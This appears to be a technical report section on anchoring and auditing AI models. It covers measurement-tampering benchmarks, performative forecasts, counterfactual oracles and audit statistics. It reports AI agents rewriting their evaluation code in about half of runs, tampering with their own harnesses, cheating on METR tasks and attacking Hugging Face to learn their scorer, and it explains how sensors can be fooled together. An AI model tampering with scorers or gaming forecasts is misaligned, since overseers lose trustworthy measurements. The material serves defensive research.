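### When the reading is good and the fact is false

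*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether a trainer can detect tampering without knowing the truth. Each case pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements. In a trusted set, which represents situations simple enough for people to understand, every measurement matches the truth. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the truth is negative. The task is to tell these fake positives from real ones without any true labels from the untrusted set.

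In one dataset, each text is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that at first holds a diamond. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are hard, whether they shine, and whether their printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already made the other two readings positive. Of the 20,000 untrusted training cases, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake, so a fifth of the cases with three positive readings were fake.

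A model that reports whether the diamond is there and one that reports what the sensors show would give the same answers on the trusted set, as they would on Christiano and colleagues' easy labels. But the untrusted set contains cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on its activations to separate these cases from the trusted ones. They applied the probe to the cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that the model represents successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering.

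| Dataset | Truth to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Three properties of the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three inspections | Three kinds of probe beat the baselines; the disagreement probe did best |
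| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three features of a rewritten version | The disagreement probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten test results | No method beat the best simple baseline |

The ceiling was a probe trained on the true labels. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to it on the diamond data and the stories, so the comparison with the baselines is more reliable. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves. Training did not push any model to evade detection, as it might if it penalised the tampering that the probe caught.

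### When several measurements help

Extra measurements help most if a failed attempt to fool them leaves some of them intact. Suppose a model tries to fool three sensors and succeeds or fails on each one independently. The trainer gives a reward of 1 if all three readings are good, −1 if they disagree and 0 if all are bad.

| Chance of fooling each sensor | All three fooled | Sensors disagree | Average reward for tampering |
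|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | −0.63 |
| 80% | 51% | 48% | +0.03 |
| 95% | 86% | 14% | +0.71 |

Penalising disagreement can teach a model to tamper more thoroughly, because skilled tampering leaves little evidence and gains reward that clumsy tampering would lose. The penalty also removes the examples of partial tampering that a detector needs to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create such examples on purpose, or that a trainer could let a model produce them in a safer test environment.

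The table also applies only if the sensors fail independently. If all three send their readings through one computer, a single change there can falsify all the readings without making them disagree. Three cameras on one network may be less useful than one camera and a person who opens the vault.

Measurements can also disagree when the model hasn't tampered with them. An honest but faulty program often passes some tests and fails others, so a penalty for mixed results would punish ordinary mistakes. Roger and colleagues note that failed tampering left no strong evidence in the text and function datasets, which may be why their methods did worse there. Someone else may also have interfered with the sensors, in which case a model that protected the readings could look much like one that faked them.

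The trainer has to collect a trusted set while tampering is impossible or easy to recognise, for example from human demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Real successes on harder tasks may then look as unfamiliar as fake ones, and a detector that flags everything unfamiliar would reject both. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal features to flag departures from its training environment. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

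A perfect detector would make the measurements trustworthy, but they would still have to capture what the trainer wants. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. Meters that haven't been tampered with can show within days whether the AI is generating electricity or just buying and reselling it, but no instrument can show that quickly whether a piece of research will turn out to be important.

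### Forecasts that change the event

Resolved forecasts can fail as an anchor even when every measurement is accurate, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring rules.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Let f(p) be the chance of a run once the forecast is public. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The function

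$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.5)(p-0.9)$$

has fixed points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It is a variation on an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. At a fixed point, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.75% | 0.0675 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
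| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 93.25% | 0.0675 |

The forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are all accurate, but 10% and 90% score much better because they make the outcome easier to predict. Both get the same score, so the score does not favor the one that probably saves the bank. Publishing 0% or 100% scores better still, even though neither is accurate.

The incentive to misreport remains when there is only one fixed point and so nothing to choose between. The expected Brier score of any published forecast is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

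$$f(p)-p=f'(p)\left(\tfrac12-p\right).$$

The error in the score-optimising forecast is the strength of the forecast's influence, f′(p), multiplied by its distance from 50%. Suppose the chance of a run is 24% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.240 (lower is better). But a forecast of 20% lowers the chance to 32% and scores 0.232, so a model that optimises its score will publish 20%.

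Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, scored with a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. So the error needn't be tiny, but 0.10 isn't an estimate of the error in real forecasting, because they drew the strength of the influence at random.

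### Changing the scoring rule

For questions with two outcomes, a trainer can make the error as small as they like by changing the scoring rule, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, whose penalty for a small error grows in proportion to $e^{Kp}$. The best-scoring forecast is then too high by f′(p)/K. With an influence of f′(p) = 0.4, setting K = 40 keeps the error to one percentage point.

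However, the rule penalises errors very unevenly. At K = 40, the penalty for a small error near 67% is $e^{40/6}$, or about 790, times the penalty for the same error near 50%. A model trained on this rule might learn very little about events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also favours an extreme fixed point when there are several. In the bank example, the exponential rule would favour the forecast near 90%, and its mirror image would favour the one near 10%.

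With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible influence of a given strength. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model has two outcomes and includes audits.

Another approach is to change what the training process optimises. The trainer can publish a forecast, record how often such events happen, and train the next forecast to match those results as if the forecast had not influenced them. If this process settles, it reaches a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcomes it produces. Training never compares the scores of different fixed points, so the starting forecast determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a model that starts at 45% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 55% moves up to 90%.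 Both final forecasts are accurate, but the choice of starting forecast affects what happens to the bank.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody acted on

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the forecast's influence from the cases that earn a reward. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability, their counterfactual oracle's answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. If E is the event that the answer stays hidden, S the score, F the quantity in question and o the answer, the reward is

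$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears because the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward.

The main drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5,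 since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In their experiment, the error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

This mismatch can be an advantage for warnings. If an oracle gives a bridge a 90% chance of collapse and engineers then repair it, the oracle is not penalized for preventing the collapse. A forecaster scored on the actual outcome would do better to avoid prompting a repair, or to predict the repair.

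The method also learns slowly. Distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 60% one takes about 320 outcomes. If 1% of answers stay hidden, collecting that many takes about 32,000 forecasts, and users have to do without the hidden answers. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Nobody can ask a second oracle the same question, because its answer could influence the event instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the hidden cases occur only in the system's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but makes the result depend on how well that model predicts what happens when nobody reads the answer.

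Training on archived questions, as in *Future-as-Label*, has much the same effect as withholding forecasts, because the events were over before the model made its forecasts. The model may still misjudge events that its published forecasts later influence. Neither approach is enough if the model can influence an event in other ways, such as by trading or sending messages.

### When the model can reach the scorer

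A faulty scoring program can corrupt every anchor it scores, whereas a faulty sensor affects only one kind of measurement. If the program marks every answer correct, the model passes 299 anchors out of 299, and would pass any larger number too. Recursive forecasting is equally vulnerable, because a corrupted final outcome would distort every forecast in the chain.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, had language models improve machine learning programs in workspaces that also contained the evaluation code. Their prompt asked for a better score and didn't mention tampering. The models changed the evaluation in about half of the runs, and none tried to read the test data during training. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score from a clean copy outside the workspace, successful tampering fell to zero, though median running time rose by 25–31%.

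The figure of one half is rough. Atinafu and Cohen used two small open models, and the rate of attempts was 50% for both. Each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so one design may account for all the attempts. They also ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the evaluation and to read the test data. The outside copy stopped every attempt to change the evaluation but none of the attempts to read the test data. Blocking access to the test data did the reverse, and only the two defences together stopped both.

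Tampering can persist when an agent rewrites its own harness, the software that runs it, evaluates it and stores its results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit the published records of five such systems. The model flagged tampering in between 18% and 85% of self-modification rounds. The definition of tampering ignores intent and includes faults such as incomplete records, so these figures are not rates of deliberate cheating.

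In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless edits. A round can contain many harmless edits, so false alarms add up. If the auditor had the same false alarm rate on real records and its errors were independent, it would flag almost half of the rounds that contained ten harmless edits and no tampering. The shares it flagged are therefore only a rough guide to how often tampering happened.

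The same problem occurs in evaluations of frontier models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and tasks over 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

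A trainer who catches tampering must decide how to count the affected anchors. Suppose a model answers 200 of 300 anchors correctly and 40 wrongly, and tampers with the other 60. Its accuracy is 67% if tampering counts as failure, 87% if it counts as success and 83% if the trainer discards those cases. For a reward, counting them as failures is safest, because the model then gains nothing from tampering that the trainer detects. All three figures may misstate the model's ability, and discarding cases is especially misleading if the model tampers mainly with the hardest ones. To estimate ability, the trainer should therefore rerun the affected cases in an environment where the model can't reach the scorer.

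A model can also influence human labels, because a rater who reads the model's argument before answering may adopt its mistake. The table shows how a model could influence each type of anchor.

| Anchor | Possible influence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted label | Persuading the rater of a wrong answer | The rater labels the case before seeing the model's answer |
| Forecast of a past event | None on the event, though the model may find the outcome in its data | Use only information from before the event |
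| Forecast of a future event | Changing the event by publishing the forecast or by acting directly | Score only forecasts nobody acted on, and limit the model's other actions |
| Later forecast used as a target | Biasing the later forecast | Score the last forecast against an outcome the model can't affect |
| External measurement | Altering the instrument or its readings | Use instruments that don't share a weak point, and compare them with cases known to be untampered |
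| Automatic test | Changing the scoring program or reading the answers | Score from an outside copy, and block access to the answers |

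## Auditing an anchored system before relying on it

An anchor used in training is weak evidence about the trained model, even if the model couldn't influence it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model needs anchors and constraints that weren't used in training, because a model can memorise particular answers and learn to satisfy particular rules.

### What to hold back

The trainer should choose the audit anchors first and then pick training anchors from the rest. The audit anchors should be a random sample of the cases the model will handle in use, as the 299-anchor calculation requires.

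Related cases should go on the same side of the split between training and audit anchors. If one wording of a question is a training anchor and another is an audit anchor, the model can pass the audit by repeating what it learned from the first. The trainer should therefore keep each constraint group whole when assigning anchors. For forecasts, the trainer should keep whole events together, so that all the questions a single election will settle are on the same side. If the model is meant for new questions, the trainer must also leave the audit groups out of the consistency loss.

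The trainer should also hold back whole families of constraints, where a family is every check of one form, such as negation. ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the rules it used without reliably improving on the others, so a good score on trained families says little about the rest. The ten rules of Paleka and colleagues would make ten families, but some of them overlap. Their rule for three events,

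$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A\text{ and }B)=P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C),$$

follows from applying the two-event conditional rule twice. Training on the shorter rule and auditing on the longer one would therefore test very little. Holding back both is a better choice, since they catch a model that answers 50% to everything.

### Three separate tests

Accuracy, calibration and consistency need separate scores because a model can do well on one and badly on another. If 30% of events happen, a forecaster that always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will happen. It also passes the negation check if it answers 70% to every negated question.

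Overall averages can hide errors that cancel out. A model whose political forecasts are ten points too high and whose economic forecasts are ten points too low can look well calibrated when the trainer pools the two groups. Consistency also varies by type of check. On questions from forecasting websites, Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 24% of the checks on "A and B" but 65% of those requiring P(A) + P(B) to equal P(A or B) + P(A and B).

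The trainer should report each score by subject and by forecast horizon. At long horizons, consistency may be the only score available. For example, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, and a model can be scored on them today.

Small groups limit what such a breakdown can show. Spreading 300 anchors over ten subjects leaves 30 for each, and even a perfect score on 30 gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 9.5%. Ten subjects and four horizons make 40 groups, so about two would fail a test at the 5% level by chance. It is better to name the few most important groups in advance and draw enough anchors for each. If the trainer samples some groups more heavily, the overall score must weight each group by its share of the target cases.

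Sampling by group can also make the overall estimate more precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's answers by its stated confidence and checked a random sample from each level. This works even when the confidence is badly calibrated, because it is used only to sort the answers. For GPT-5.5 on a test of general knowledge, 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each level's share of the sample matched its share of the answers. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points. Taking the same number from every level gave 4.6, because most of the labels were used on levels with few answers.

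### Correcting the model's own estimate

A trainer may have 10,000 forecasts but outcomes for only a few hundred. The model's own probabilities give a first estimate of how accurate all 10,000 are. If an event has the probability p that the model states, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so a forecast of 90% implies a score of 0.09. This estimate is too favorable when the model is overconfident. For example, a model that answers only 0% or 100% gets a perfect estimated score of zero, even if many of its answers are wrong.

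Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to correct such estimates. The trainer averages the implied score over all N cases, then adds the average difference between the actual and the implied score on the n anchored ones:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[y_j-f(x_j)\bigr].$$

Here f is the implied score and y the actual one. With $\sigma_d$ for the standard deviation of the differences and $\sigma_f$ for that of the implied scores, the 95% confidence interval is

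$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose the 10,000 forecasts imply an average Brier score of 0.12. The trainer draws 300 of them at random and waits for the outcomes. On those 300, the actual score is worse than the implied one by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The margin is 1.96 × 0.25/√300, or about 0.03, since the second term under the root adds almost nothing when N is 10,000. The model's true average score is therefore probably between 0.14 and 0.20, so the implied 0.12 is too low. A trainer would see a gap of 0.05 if the model answered 90% for events that happen 84% of the time.

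In this case the method mainly removes the bias and adds little precision. Most of the variation in Brier scores comes from the outcomes, which the implied scores can't predict. If the implied scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 and were unrelated to the differences, the correction with 300 anchors would be about as precise as averaging 330 actual scores. The gain is larger when predictions closely match the truth. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with an image classifier, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

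Their method doesn't require good predictions, since poor ones only widen the interval. The interval can then be wider than the one from the anchors alone, so *PPI++* (2023), a later version, automatically sets how much weight to give the predictions. Leaving the predictions uncorrected is much riskier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used language models to judge other models' answers, and some of the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value. The *PPI++* intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

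The guarantee requires that the anchors played no part in making the predictions, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. Suppose the 300 were training anchors that the model had memorised, so that it gave 99% to every correct answer. The actual score would be 0.0001 and the implied one 0.0099, and the "corrected" estimate would be 0.11 instead of 0.17. When labels are scarce, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses the same labels for training and correction. It trains several models, each without part of the labels, and corrects each model on the part it didn't see. This suits a researcher who wants to estimate a fact about the world, but it is less help in auditing one finished model, because the audit still needs anchors that this model has never seen.

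The interval also assumes independent outcomes. If the 300 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the margin would grow from 0.028 to 0.039.

### Why the first forecasts to resolve mislead

A trainer might save time by using the first 300 forecasts that resolve instead of a random 300. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 forecasts are about the next month, and their actual scores are only 0.01 worse than the implied ones. For the other 8,000 the gap is 0.06, so the average gap is still 0.05. The first 300 to resolve all come from the short-horizon group, so the corrected estimate is 0.13 ± 0.03, which excludes the true value of 0.17. Using 1,200 early forecasts would be worse, because the margin would shrink to 0.014 around the same wrong estimate.

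The error can also go the other way, because questions about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only to "yes". If a model correctly gives each of a set of such events a 30% chance, the ones that resolve early all get a Brier score of 0.49, while the expected average for the whole set is 0.21. Judged on the early resolutions alone, the model looks far worse than it is.

Reweighting can sometimes correct for anchors that aren't a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this when the trainer knows how much more common each kind of case is among the targets than among the anchors. It works only if outcomes depend on the features of a case in the same way in both sets, and if every kind of target case appears among the anchors. If the targets include ten-year forecasts and the anchors don't, for example, reweighting can't fill the gap.

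As with training questions, the trainer should fix the sample in advance and wait for every question in it to resolve. If a fifth of the sample is still open at the audit, the trainer can report the worst and best cases, as Choi and colleagues do for unchecked answers. If the average score on the resolved four-fifths is 0.15, the average for the whole sample must be between 0.12 and 0.32.

### When the judges know less than the model

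Anchors on hard questions may have to come from people who are less accurate than the model. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) asked whether these people's labels can still be used to show that the model is more accurate than they are. Their two-step argument does not use any correct answers.

The first step gives an upper limit on the raters' accuracy. Two raters who are both right must agree. If each is at least as likely to be right when the other is right as they are overall, they agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Raters who agree on 81% of cases can therefore be at most 90% accurate on average, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

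The second step finds a lower bound on the model's accuracy, assuming that where the raters' majority answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The model's accuracy is then at least its rate of agreement with the majority. A model that matches the majority on 92% of cases would be at least 92% accurate, and so better than the average rater.

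Xu and colleagues estimated an upper limit of 87.9% on the average person's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, using 10,000 test items that were each labelled by five people. The best model matched the combined labels on 91.9% of the items, and they report 99.99% confidence that it was better than the average person. But the 87.9% limit is an approximation that becomes exact only with many raters. Their strict limit is 90.4%, and using it in the same formula lowers the confidence to about 70%.

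The second assumption is a serious problem for the models discussed here, because a human simulator violates it. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but only a 40% chance on the other 30% because of a common misconception. The average rater is right 75% of the time, and two raters agree 73% of the time, which limits their accuracy to 85%. A model that always gives the majority answer of a large group would agree with that majority 100% of the time, so it would pass the test as superhuman. But it would be wrong on every misconception question and so only 70% accurate, which is worse than the average rater.

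Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two simple image tasks with known answers, and both held. For other tasks, they recommend collecting a few trusted labels to check them. The second assumption concerns only cases where the majority is wrong. If the majority is wrong on 5% of cases, only about 15 of 300 trusted labels collected at random could be used to check it.

More raters can't replace this check. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains that methods without labels can estimate each judge's error rate against a hidden variable, but the judges' answers can't show whether that variable is the truth or a shared belief. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking one language model several times also adds little when the errors in its answers are correlated.

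A weak judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. Model X correctly answers every question the judge gets right and half of the ones the judge gets wrong, while model Y answers every question correctly. The judge agrees with X on 90% of questions, because they share some mistakes, but with Y on only 80%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always occurs when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right.

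A few trusted labels can correct the judge's bias, but a weak judge then saves little labeling work. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, so a trainer who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify a failure rate in this way. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. It would then flag 13.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. If the trainer estimated the judge's error rates from 300 human labels, 15 of them failures, the paper's formula lowers the pass mark to 10.5% to allow for the uncertainty. The judge would flag 10% of even a perfect model's answers, so with 10,000 judged answers,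 a model still needs a failure rate of about 0.8% to have an even chance of passing. With the 300 human labels alone, it would need a rate of about 3%, so using the judge makes the test worse here. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of good answers, using it would help slightly.

Choi and colleagues found the same on real models. Only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge and a model would have saved human labels on the general knowledge test, and none would have on a test with images. This is partly because they used a classical correction formula, which gave intervals about three times as wide as those from *PPI++* in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. But a better formula would still be subject to Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit.

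Specialists can sometimes certify a model on questions that none of them can answer alone. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), each expert only rules out an option in their own field. If a question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random, a wrong model answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option ruled out. A model that gives the ruled-out option 5% of the time is therefore wrong 15% of the time. In this example, matching the precision of ordinary labels would take about 3.4 times as many labels that only rule out an option.

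### Reading the results

The table assumes that the trainer has enough audit anchors to distinguish each result from chance.

| Reading | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, and accurate on audit anchors | Training has reached a solution close to the truth for the kinds of case tested | Use the model for those subjects and horizons, and keep testing it on new anchors |
| Consistent but wrong on audit anchors | A false coherent solution, such as a shared misconception | Recheck some labels, then add training anchors where this solution and the truth differ; a higher λ won't help |
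| Accurate on audit anchors but inconsistent elsewhere | The anchors cover only some kinds of case, or a constraint is false | Check the broken constraints by hand, then label cases from the inconsistent groups |
| Accurate on training anchors only | The model has memorised them as exceptions, or they were easier than the target cases | Place anchors inside constraint groups, make fewer passes over them, and audit again with unused ones |
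| Accurate at short horizons only | Small errors compound along the chain of forecasts, or the links learned from short questions don't hold later | Limit use to the tested horizons, and compare chained year-ahead forecasts with outcomes before extending them |

The first reading also fits a model that reports what experts believe, if those experts supplied the audit labels. The trainer can rule this out only with audit anchors on which the experts were wrong, and should report results on those anchors separately from results on the random sample. Once the trainer changes the system in response to an audit, that audit's anchors no longer provide an independent test.
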